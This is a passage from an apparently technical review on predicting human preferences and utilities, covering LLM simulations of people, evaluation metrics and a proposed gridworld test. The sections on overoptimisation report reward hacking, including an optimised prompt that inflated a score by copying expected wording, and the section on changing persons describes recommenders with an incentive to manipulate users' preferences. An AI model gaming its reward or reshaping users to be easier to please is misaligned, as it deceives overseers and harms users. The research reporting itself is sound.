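An experimenter who trains a predictor on simulated users has to decide how common each preference is and how users act on it. A pretrained model has already learned some assumptions about both from text in which people describe what they chose, why they chose it and whether they regretted it. This saves a great deal of work, but nobody can look up or correct these assumptions the way the experimenter could with the simulated users in the reminder example.

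Later training can also distort what the model learned from people. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested language models on Psych-201, a collection of 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, nearly always predicted the responses better than versions trained further to be useful assistants. The average gap was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. But among Alibaba's Qwen models, the gap for instruction-following versions grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations. Most researchers still prompt an assistant, because assistants are easier to use.

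A model's training data may also include the test. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, checked whether language models imitating particular people would show a default effect, the tendency to stay with the option that is already selected. The models showed a strong effect in a classic experiment and none in a newly designed one, probably because they had learned the classic experiment's published result. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) lists the same problem as a limitation of its own tests, since outsiders can't check what a company's model was trained on.

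### Centaur

Centaur is a language model fine-tuned to predict choices in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues collected 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments into a dataset called Psych-101, and rewrote each session as text (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, *Nature*, 2025). For example, one transcript records that lottery N offers 4 points with 80% probability, that lottery U offers 3 points for certain, and that the participant pressed U.

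The predictor was built from Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Those parameters stayed fixed, and training changed only a small set of added ones, equal to 0.15% of the total. The training loss counted only the participants' responses, so the model learned to predict what people chose and not the wording of the experiments. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

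The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. It predicted their choices better than specialised cognitive models, such as prospect theory, in all but one of the experiments they compared. They also tested it on experiments that differed from the training ones. The table converts their results into the typical (geometric mean) probability that each model gave to a participant's choice.

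| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines, a number absent from training | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, a subject absent from training | 19% | 15% | – |

These are substantial gains in predicting behaviour, but not necessarily in predicting utility. Many of the experiments tell participants what to aim for, such as winning points, so their choices show more about how people learn and make mistakes than about what they value. Centaur adapts to a participant only through their earlier choices in the same session. Binz and colleagues left individual differences for later work and would like to add details such as age and personality to the transcripts.

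### Tests with the instructions removed

Several researchers suspected that Centaur was continuing patterns in people's key presses instead of using the task. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) found that Centaur beat the cognitive models even when it wasn't given the task. On other tasks, Centaur did worse than those models when it wasn't given the participant's earlier choices.

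In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) changed the transcripts of the four tasks on which Centaur had done best in three ways. They deleted the instructions, deleted everything except the key presses, or replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two when only the key presses remained. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. But it predicted best with the original transcripts, so it did use some of the information they had removed.

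The test with the misleading instruction is weaker evidence than it looks. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant did, and the rest of the transcript showed participants pressing other keys after being told to press only J. A good predictor would therefore predict that they would keep ignoring the instruction. The test with only key presses doesn't have this problem.

A broader test favours Centaur's approach. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained smaller models on Psych-101 and removed information from 27 experiments. They scored how much of each model's advantage over chance remained:

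R = (ln k − loss after removal) / (ln k − original loss)

where k is the number of possible responses and ln k is the loss from guessing. R is 1 if the model predicts as well as before and 0 if it does no better than chance.

| What the transcript contains | R, averaged over eight models |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| Key presses, with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points" for what the participant saw and won | −0.12 |
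| Key presses and a list of the allowed keys | −0.26 |

The instructions mattered little, as Liu and Ding had found, but the models relied heavily on what participants saw and what happened after each choice. Oh and Gobet reproduced Xie and Zhu's finding on two tasks, but it did not hold on average. The models had not been trained on such vague transcripts, which may explain part of the drop below chance.

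Predicting the next choice from a real person's history is also easier than simulating a whole session, where the model's own choices go back into the transcript and its errors can build up. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur scored about as well as people on a slot-machine game and explored in a similar way. But *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that Centaur failed to reproduce a characteristic human pattern on the same game, and that on another task it sometimes kept choosing an option that no longer gave rewards. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, a research group led by Bowers found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's.

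For its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Live Science asked Centaur's developers about Liu and Ding's results, but they did not reply. Their later paper on Psych-201 doesn't address the missing instructions, but it reports a new test in which Centaur improved predictions by an average of 0.28 standard deviations on tasks outside its training data. This is good evidence that Centaur did more than memorise its training experiments.

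It is still uncertain how far this kind of model transfers. Oh and Gobet tested 14 fine-tuned models on 18 new experiments, and only three did better than the best model without fine-tuning, which was as large as any of them. In *Social Contract AI*, an assistant learned whether simulated players had selfish or altruistic preferences in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide something and the other accepts or refuses. This assistant, too, generalised poorly when the players divided something it had not seen before, such as grams of medicine.

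### Simulating a particular person

To predict individuals, researchers need a detailed record of each one. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. The participants also answered surveys and played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. In the revised version of the study, the researchers used Claude Opus 5.5 to imitate each participant. They withheld the answers the model had to predict and removed test questions that overlapped substantially with the interview.

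| Source of the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly | Average error in the games (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 0.39 |
| The sample's most common answer, or its average in the games | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.29 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

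On the survey, using personal records improved predictions over treating everyone alike. The model given both records agreed with its own participant 73% of the time and with a generic simulation of no particular person 64% of the time. A model given only demographic details agreed with its participant 61% of the time and with the generic simulation 75% of the time.

The interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten, and a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, someone who says they are a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Such an inference concerns a fact about the person's life rather than what they value. A conventional statistical model did about as well as the best prompted simulation, scoring 72.6%, but unlike the language model, it needed other people's answers to the same questions.

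In the games, no prompted simulation predicted a participant's choices clearly better than the average choice did. The simulations tended to maximise their earnings more than people do. Park and colleagues suggest that people may describe their values accurately in an interview without revealing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. The poor predictions in the games are the study's most worrying result for a utility predictor, because the games are the part where participants gave something up to get what they wanted.

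### The digital-twin mega-study

A digital twin is a language model prompted with one person's data to answer as that person would. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) provides data for building such twins, with answers from over 2,000 Americans to more than 500 questions about their personality, thinking, finances and background. Its twins answered withheld questions with 72% accuracy. But the original study didn't compare them with twins built from demographic details alone, and the test questions came from well-known experiments that might have been in the language model's training data.

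Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. Accuracy was 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's range, so a twin that answered 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale of 1 to 7 scored 0.83. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which is high only if people who gave higher answers tended to have twins that did too.

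| What the language model received | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, without a language model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All of the person's answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The accuracy of 0.748 was only slightly higher than the 0.734 scored by a model that knew nothing about the person. The difference between full twins and demographic ones was small enough to be chance. The full record helped slightly to tell people apart. If answers follow a bell curve, a predictor with a correlation of 0.197 correctly picks which of two people will give the higher answer about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

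The twins' answers were also too similar to one another. They varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average they were closer to the answers of a model with no personal information than to those of the people the twins imitated. Peng and colleagues tried other language models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Centaur, but the highest average correlation in any version was 0.232, from the original model, GPT-4.1, at a temperature of zero.

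Park and colleagues' better results probably have several causes. Their survey questions were closer to the material in the records, while many of Peng and colleagues' studies used new situations. Claude Opus 5.5 is also a newer model than those in the mega-study. Running both sets of questions with the same model and the same kind of record would separate these explanations, but nobody has done this yet.

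Short descriptions of a person add even less when a model already has that person's choices. In their work on Psych-201, Binz and colleagues added participants' age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results to the transcripts. The effect on predictions of individual responses ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations. It was no larger in studies of child development, where age is known to matter.

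### Predictors built from computer logs

A log of computer use records what people do, rather than what they say about themselves in interviews and surveys, and can cover months without requiring them to answer questions. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) predicts a user's next actions from such logs. In one example, the user switched between a cricket match and charts from a machine-learning experiment. The better of two predictions was that the user would return to the match in full screen and then go back to the charts. The other ended with the user reading YouTube comments.

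A correct prediction here doesn't determine the user's utilities. The user may love cricket and check the charts out of duty, or may be absorbed in the experiment and watch cricket while it runs. An assistant would need to know which is true to decide whether to help by summarising the charts so that the user can watch the match, or by hiding the match until the work is finished.

*Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (2026) gets closer to the user's purpose by having a language model group clicks and keystrokes into meaningful steps and then into activities. The model works backwards from the end of a session because later results help to explain earlier actions. If a session ends with a booked flight, for instance, the earlier searches were probably about the trip. This could identify the user's goal, but not how much they value it, what they would pay for it or whether they would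 prefer to spend the afternoon differently. To learn these things, a researcher could ask the user to compare some of the activities afterwards.

### Averages, differences and reflection

A language model can predict people well in general without telling them apart. Suppose Maya rates a new park 2 out of 7 and Tom rates it 4. A model that predicts 3 for both gets the average right but misses the difference between them. Another model might predict 3 for Maya and 5 for Tom. It is also off by 1 point for each person, but it correctly predicts that Tom likes the park more. Peng and colleagues use similar numbers to explain how personal data can raise correlation while leaving accuracy almost unchanged.

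Language models can predict averages, at least on familiar kinds of question. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) predicted how groups would answer surveys without using any individual records. It got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, given a few examples, got 82.9% and 80.9%. On new questions, the two Claude models' predicted shares for each answer were wrong by only 3 to 4% of respondents in total. A predictor could do this well while learning nothing about Maya beyond what is true of her whole group.

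Evidence on whether the models can predict how individuals differ is mixed. Park and colleagues showed that they can for survey answers, and Peng and colleagues found a weak effect across a wider range of outcomes. In the economic games, richer records did not improve predictions.

None of these studies tested whether a model can predict what a person would value on reflection, after learning the relevant facts and having time to think. Park and colleagues asked participants the same questions again two weeks later, but only to measure how consistent their answers were. To test this, a researcher could record a model's predictions, give participants new information and time to discuss it, and check whether the model had predicted who would change their mind.

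A language model will readily answer a question about what somebody would want on reflection, and the answer may sound wise even if it isn't based on that person's record. Peng and colleagues' twins, which are language models imitating particular people, reported less use of Netflix and TikTok than those people did, and were more willing to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare. These differences ran in the same direction across many participants, so they may come from the model's training, and an experimenter could mistake them for insight into people's better judgement.

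## Measuring how good the prediction is

Researchers can compare a predictor's output with choices left out of its training data, with a known utility function, or with what happens when somebody acts on that output. Almost every dataset contains choices to predict, but a predictor can predict those choices accurately even when its utility estimates are badly wrong.

### Held-out choices

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of held-out choices the predictor gets right. It counts a confident prediction the same as one that is nearly a coin toss. Log loss, which takes confidence into account, is the average of −ln P, where P is the probability the predictor gave to the option the person chose.

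Suppose two predictors each get 9 out of 10 of Maya's choices right. One always gives its top option a 90% chance, and its log loss is 0.33. The other always gives its top option a 99.9% chance, and its log loss is 0.69, the same as for tossing a coin, because the loss on each mistake is 6.9.

The overconfident predictor is badly calibrated. Calibration means that when a predictor gives options a 70% chance, people choose them about 70% of the time. Calibration matters because Bradley–Terry converts probabilities into differences in utility. A probability of 90% implies a difference of 2.2, while 99.9% implies 6.9. However, a predictor can be calibrated without knowing anything about Maya. If 60% of people prefer A to B, a predictor that gives everybody a 60% chance of choosing A is perfectly calibrated. Comparing it with a population baseline and an other-user control would show that it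 knows nothing specific to Maya.

Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) point out in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* that accuracy also counts every correct prediction as equally valuable. In their example, a school trains a model to predict which students would pass a final exam with extra help. Better predictions lead to more passes, but the model doesn't account for how much each student would benefit from passing. Likewise, a predictor that is right about 99 of Maya's snacks and wrong about her operation has an accuracy of 99%.

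None of these measures can separate explanations that imply the same behaviour, so they would give the three accounts of the smoker identical scores.

### Noise ceilings

People sometimes answer the same question differently, so even a perfect predictor will get some choices wrong. Suppose Maya picks the option she favours with probability p each time, and her errors are independent. Two of her answers match if she picks her favoured option both times or the other option both times, which has a probability of

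p² + (1 − p)²

If her answers match 82% of the time when a question is repeated, the probability p that she picks her favoured option is 0.9, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The best possible predictor always names that option, so it is right 90% of the time, which is the noise ceiling. If a is the share of answers that match, the ceiling is (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

This assumes that Maya errs equally often on every question. Suppose instead that she always gives the same answer to 64% of the questions and answers the other 36% at random. Her answers still match 82% of the time, but the ceiling is now also 82%. Any other mixture of easy and hard questions with the same match rate puts the ceiling between 82% and 90%. Asking each question many times avoids the problem, since we can then measure the ceiling directly as how often people give their usual answer.

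*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) measures how consistently people answer when asked repeatedly which of two patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of its two studies, 82 people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. Participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time for pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, but only 86 to 88% of the time for controversial pairs. A prediction accuracy of 85% would therefore be excellent on the controversial pairs and poor on the others. These percentages slightly overstate the highest accuracy a prediction could reach, because even in 20 tosses of a fair coin, the more frequent side comes up about 59% of the time on average.

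*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of the same kind of choice, followed 404 people for three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated question 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when each patient had several advantages. Predictive models had error rates 5 to 16% higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable.

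Some of this instability may come from considered changes of mind rather than noise. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants gradually took fewer factors into account, which might be one such change. A noise ceiling treats these changes as random errors, so a predictor isn't penalised for missing them. Choices alone don't show which changes the person would stand by.

Dividing a predictor's accuracy by people's retest accuracy can make a weak predictor look strong. *Twin-2K-500* reports that its digital twins reached 88% of the participants' retest accuracy (71.7% compared with 81.7%). But random answers scored 59.2%, which is 72% of the participants' retest accuracy. The twins' improvement over random answers was only 56% of the participants'. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* cites a similar figure of 86% for agents built from interviews and surveys, which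 also needs to be corrected for the score of random answers.

For ratings, the ceiling on the correlation between predictions and answers is the square root of the ratings' reliability, which is the correlation between two equivalent sets of ratings. If Maya's ratings on two occasions correlate at 0.64, no prediction can be expected to correlate with either set above 0.8. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) lowers the ceiling further when retraining the same network gives different predictions. If the predictions of two trained copies correlate at 0.81, the ceiling becomes √(0.64 × 0.81), or 0.72.

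### Completeness

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, combine a baseline and a ceiling into one number. Completeness is the share of the achievable improvement over the baseline that a model captures:

completeness = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

In one dataset, 179 students in Zurich stated certainty equivalents for 50 gambles. A lookup table that predicts the average answer to each gamble in the training data gave an estimate of the lowest achievable error.

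| Prediction | Average squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| The gamble's average payout | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

For prospect theory, the calculation is (103.81 − 67.38) / (103.81 − 65.58), or about 95%. No prediction based only on the prizes and probabilities could do much better, even though prospect theory's error of 67.38 looks large. According to *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), several papers have found economic models to be nearly complete. But when Fudenberg and colleagues asked people to make up sequences of coin tosses, the best model of people's mistakes was only 24% complete.

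Prospect theory can be 95% complete and still predict individuals poorly, because the lookup table it is compared with has only one entry per gamble. All differences between students therefore count as noise. If knowing the student could reduce the lowest achievable error to 40, the same prospect theory predictions would be only 57% complete. Estimating the lowest achievable error for a personal predictor requires repeated answers from the same person.

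A model's completeness also depends on the questions it is tested on. One model of how people play unfamiliar games was 68% complete on one set of games and 97% complete on another, in which one move was much better than the rest against an opponent playing at random.

A model may also score highly because it can fit almost anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore reports completeness together with restrictiveness, which measures how much conceivable behaviour a model rules out. Restrictiveness is especially relevant to black boxes, which rule out very little. Comparing theories with and without fitting, as Einsiedler does, is another way to detect excess flexibility.

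### Comparison with a known utility function

If the experimenter set the user's utility, they can compare the prediction with it directly. One measure is rank correlation, a common version of which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

Suppose Maya chooses among the same three dishes every day, and two predictors estimate her utilities.

| | Dish A | Dish B | Dish C | Pairs in the right order | Rank correlation | STARC distance |
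|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's true utility | 10 | 1 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Predictor X | 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 of 3 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Predictor Y | 8 | 9 | 0 | 2 of 3 | 0.33 | 1.01 |

Predictor X confuses two dishes that Maya values almost equally. Predictor Y makes a much more serious mistake by putting B above A, yet its rank correlation is the same. The ordinary distance between the predicted and true utilities would reveal the difference, but it would also penalise a predictor that gave 110, 101 and 100, even though these lead to the same choices as the true utilities.

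Two better measures ignore such harmless differences. Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced EPIC in 2020, and Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, developed a family of distances with stronger guarantees. In the case of the three dishes, a STARC distance takes three steps:

1. Subtract the average from each list of utilities, so that adding a constant has no effect. Maya's become 6.33, −2.67 and −3.67, and Predictor Y's become 2.33, 3.33 and −5.67.
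2. Divide each list by its length, the square root of the sum of its squares, so that the unit has no effect. The lists are now 0.81, −0.34, −0.47 and 0.33, 0.48, −0.81.
3. Calculate the straight-line distance between the lists, which is 1.01. Identical lists have a distance of 0 and opposite lists a distance of 2.

EPIC instead finds the correlation ρ between the rewards after the first step and calculates √((1 − ρ) / 2). This gives 0.50 for Predictor Y, half the STARC distance.

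If actions affect what happens later, the first step must also remove potential shaping, which moves reward between steps without changing which plans are best. One STARC method replaces each reward with the average, over the action's possible results s′, of

r(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′)

where V(s) is the total reward that an agent acting at random would expect from s onwards. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward and lowers V(s) by Φ(s), so its effects cancel.

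EPIC also removes shaping, but it doesn't average over an action's possible results. For the machine that gives tea or coffee with equal probability, STARC treats rewards of 1 for each drink as equivalent to rewards of 2 for tea and 0 for coffee, while EPIC can give them a nonzero distance. The difference doesn't matter until Maya moves to the building where the machine gives only coffee. To find out whether a predictor will still work there, a researcher has to calculate the STARC distance using the new machine's odds.

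Skalse and colleagues prove that a small STARC distance guarantees a small loss from acting on the wrong reward function, relative to the gap between the best and worst plans. They also prove that a large distance makes a large loss possible. A small EPIC distance guarantees only that the loss is small relative to the overall size of the rewards, and the rewards can be large even when nothing Maya does changes her total much.

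In a test on 49,152 pairs of random reward functions in small artificial environments, EPIC had a correlation of 0.778 with the loss from acting on the wrong function, and DARD, a related measure, had one of 0.782. The corresponding STARC measure reached 0.856, or 0.873 when it added up absolute differences instead of using straight-line distance. A different way of measuring size and distance reduced EPIC's correlation to 0.052.

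The distances are harder to estimate in environments with continuous movement. In a simulated reaching task, the researchers estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward function and a shaped copy of it, although the true distance was zero. The estimate was 1.26 for a reward function with a second target, 1.38 for a random one and 1.71 for the exact opposite. The order was right, so such estimates can help to choose between predictors, but they can't show that one is accurate.

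### Acting on the prediction

Regret is the utility that a person loses when somebody acts on the prediction instead of the truth:

regret = u(best available option) − u(option with the highest predicted utility)

An assistant using Predictor X orders dish A for Maya, so her regret is zero. With Predictor Y, it orders dish B and she loses 9 out of a possible 10, even though both predictors got two of the three pairs right. If a predictor ranks 100 dishes perfectly except that it puts the worst one first, it gets 98% of pairs right, but the assistant still orders the worst dish.

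Low regret on one menu doesn't show that the predicted utilities are right. If dish A sells out, for instance, an assistant using Predictor X will wrongly order C instead of B. A researcher can catch more of these errors by measuring regret on many menus and including some gambles. Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat measures like regret as their weakest kind, because they only require getting the best action right. A stronger measure requires the predicted utilities to imply the right probability for every choice by a Boltzmann-rational person, and the strongest compares the utilities themselves.

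When a task takes many steps, high regret may also come from poor planning, as when a robot never learns to grasp the object. Training a robot for every predictor also takes a lot of compute, which is one reason to use EPIC or STARC first.

### Why selection favours overestimates

The option with the highest predicted utility is often one that the predictor overestimates, which is why robots trained with Supervised Reward Inference sometimes settled on false peaks. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) connects this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the prize by the most. According to *Decision System Engineering* (2026), the average overestimate when choosing the best-scoring of N options is

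√(V(1 − λ)) × m

where V is the variance of the errors, λ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences, and m is the average maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve. The table assumes errors with a standard deviation of 1.

| Number of options | Overestimate if all are equally good | Overestimate if real differences are as large as the errors | Real gain in that case |
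|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

In the last two columns, the chosen option is only half as good as its score suggests, but choosing from more options still helps. More options can make the result worse if the predictor is very wrong about a few of them. Suppose 1 option in 1,000 has a true utility of −5 because of a flaw that the predictor mistakes for a great strength, so it is always chosen when available. With 10 options, the average real gain is about 1.0, and with 100 it is 1.1. With 1,000, a flawed option is available 63% of the time, and the average falls to −2.3. A test on randomly chosen options would probably miss the flaw.

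Moving every score towards the average can correct the overestimate. If real differences are as large as the errors, halving each score's distance from the average would remove it. But the same option would still have the highest score, and the correction requires knowing how large the errors are.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows that accuracy, stability, calibration and even a separate model trained on held-out data can't rule out false gains. This holds even if the data come from a randomised trial, and simple linear models may be affected more than black boxes. A safer check uses real outcomes that played no part in the choice. For example, if a service once recommended films at random, researchers can look at what happened when the random recommendation matched the predictor's choice. They could also ask Maya about the winning options afterwards.

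### How much optimisation the data can support

In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect, called overoptimisation, with reward models for chatbots. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then optimised responses against the smaller models and scored those responses with the gold model. As optimisation increased, the gold score first rose and then levelled off or fell, while the smaller models' own scores kept rising.

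Gao and colleagues did not find a clear rule for how the gain depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have now proposed one. In their theoretical model, the average gain in true utility is at most

σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of true utility among responses, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. K measures how far optimisation moves the system from its original behaviour. For best-of-N selection, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, K is about ln N − 1.

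The amount of data limits how much optimisation can help, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and the model assumes that the comparisons give no information about any others. The best of 2M draws from a bell curve is only about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above average, and optimising beyond that point can't help and may do harm.

Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model, then used them to choose from up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For the smallest reward model, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A formula using ln M explained 99.0%, so only the tests with larger models clearly favoured the square root. The pattern held, with a slightly looser fit, when noise reversed about a third of the labels.

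The gain grows very slowly with the number of comparisons, M. If it is proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%, and doubling the gain at 600 would take about 130 billion comparisons. The formula also implies that N should grow at most roughly in proportion to M, so a predictor fitted to a few dozen of one person's choices should not select from millions of options. However, these experiments measure how far one model departs from another, and the researchers leave tests with human preferences for future work.

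Overoptimisation doesn't always follow the same curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that overestimating everything by the same amount does no harm, because the ranking is still right. In other cases, quality can fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The paper also describes an optimised prompt that raised the score for an AI system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the expected wording, without making the system more precise at finding defects. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines in quality in methods that train a chatbot directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model.

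### When acting changes the person

Regret assumes that the person's utility stays the same, but an assistant's actions can change it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a recommender shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. His original self scores the first recommendation at −100, and his new self scores each later one at +100. After three recommendations the total is +100, so a recommender that adds up the scores he gives at the time of each recommendation has an incentive to change him.

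Aiyen's 2022 proposal would score everything by Bob's utility at the start. The recommender would then leave the original Bob alone, which seems right. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the recommender learns his utility, it will keep him one, and if he later changes his mind, it will try to change him back.

Scoring by initial utility removes one reason to manipulate people, but it doesn't solve the problem, because it can also give the system a reason to change them. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that maximises his initial utility will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

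Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose utility counts and find flaws in all of them. The table gives five.

| Utility used for scoring | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's utility at each moment | The system changes people so that they are easier to please |
| Their utility at the end | The system can ignore every earlier objection |
| Their utility at the start | The system prevents changes of mind, or pushes people into lives they come to hate |
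| The utility they would have had without the system | The system can't help people to improve on that, and could still make Derek a poet |
| All their possible utilities, acting only if none is worse off than with no action | Often no action qualifies |

Bob's two selves disagree about every recommendation of a conspiracy theory, so under the last rule the recommender could never show him one. This would be good for the original Bob, but the same rule could stop a therapy chatbot from questioning harmful beliefs that a patient still holds. In such cases, researchers can report regret separately for the person's initial and later utilities, which would at least show when an apparently good result depends on having changed the person.

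## How to run a minimal test

A test of utility prediction has to include cases where people's behaviour conflicts with what they value, because otherwise a model that only predicts behaviour could pass. It should check whether a predictor gives the right utility in such cases, for people, outcomes and kinds of error that were absent from its training data. None of the studies described so far tests all of this. Schwarzer and colleagues, for example, tested their predictor on new goals, but always with the same kind of demonstration as in training.

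This proposed design for a small team combines parts of published studies but is itself untested. Its sizes and pass marks are judgement calls. In stage one, the users are simulated, so the team knows their utilities. In stage two, people play for payoffs that the team assigns. In stage three, people choose according to their own preferences, which nobody knows for certain.

### Stage one: simulated users in a small world

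The 14 × 14 gridworld from Shah and colleagues' experiments is large enough for a minimal test. Seven of its squares carry a reward. In the version that Schwarzer and colleagues ran, the user starts in the centre, each move reduces the reward by 0.01, and a fifth of moves can go astray. The rewards belong to particular squares, so the team couldn't test a predictor on a new kind of outcome. The team should instead put an object on each of the seven squares and let the user collect one object per game. Four colours, four shapes and four sizes would give 64 kinds of object.

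Each user's utility for an object o is

u(o) = 0.5 c(o) + 0.87 p(o)

where c is a taste that all users share and p is a personal taste drawn separately for each user. Both average zero across the objects and have a standard deviation of 1. A quarter of the variation in utility is then shared, so a population baseline that had learned c perfectly would put about two-thirds of pairs in the right order. Without a shared part, that baseline would be no better than guessing and too easy to beat.

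The team should draw p in several ways, so that no single formula fits everyone. For a third of users, it could be a weighted sum of colour, shape and size. For another third, it could come from a Gaussian process, which gives similar objects similar utilities. The rest could have conditional tastes, such as liking red objects only if they are small.

The users should also err in different ways.

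| Group | Kind of user | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy | Boltzmann | Makes better moves more often, with β between 0.5 and 3 |
| Noisy | Distracted | Heads for a random square on 30% of moves |
| Biased | Short-sighted | Plans only four moves ahead |
| Biased | Overconfident | Ignores the chance that a move goes astray |
| Biased | Tempted | Grabs any object of one colour within three squares, whatever it is worth |
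| Biased | Confused | Misunderstands the buttons, for example expecting "left" to move it down |
| Indicative | Pointing | Takes three steps towards the object it values most, then stops |
| Indicative | Mirrored | Walks in a circle around the square opposite that object |

The confused user comes from *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, in which Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) scrambled a simulated user's controls. The tempted user resembles one of Shah and colleagues' demonstrators, which foresaw that a small nearby reward would tempt it and took a longer, more dangerous route to avoid it. The tempted user should take a similar detour on some maps, because the detour is a sign that it doesn't want what it grabs. Leaving the craving out of the utility is a normative assumption, which the team should state.

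Each user's record contains 20 games. It should also include the user's reactions to five objects they didn't ask for. The user keeps or throws away each object, making the right decision 80% of the time. These reactions provide evidence that means the same for every kind of user, and without such evidence it might be impossible for the predictor to handle an unfamiliar kind of error. For example, a predictor trained only on users who walk towards what they want would have no reason to interpret a mirrored user correctly.

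### What to hold out and how to score it

Every test should involve new people, new outcomes and a new kind of error at the same time:

- The test users have newly drawn utilities.
- Sixteen of the 64 kinds of object never appear in the training data or in a test user's record, and all the test questions are about these. The other 48 must still include every colour, shape and size.
- The predictor trains on seven kinds of user and is tested on the eighth. The team repeats this eight times, leaving out a different kind each time.

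The most important questions are about reversed pairs, in which the user tends to choose the object they value less. The team can find these pairs by putting both objects on new maps and running the user's code 100 times. For example, if a tempted user values a blue cube at 1 and a red ball at −1 but grabs the ball in 70 runs, the pair is reversed, and the predictor should rank the cube first.

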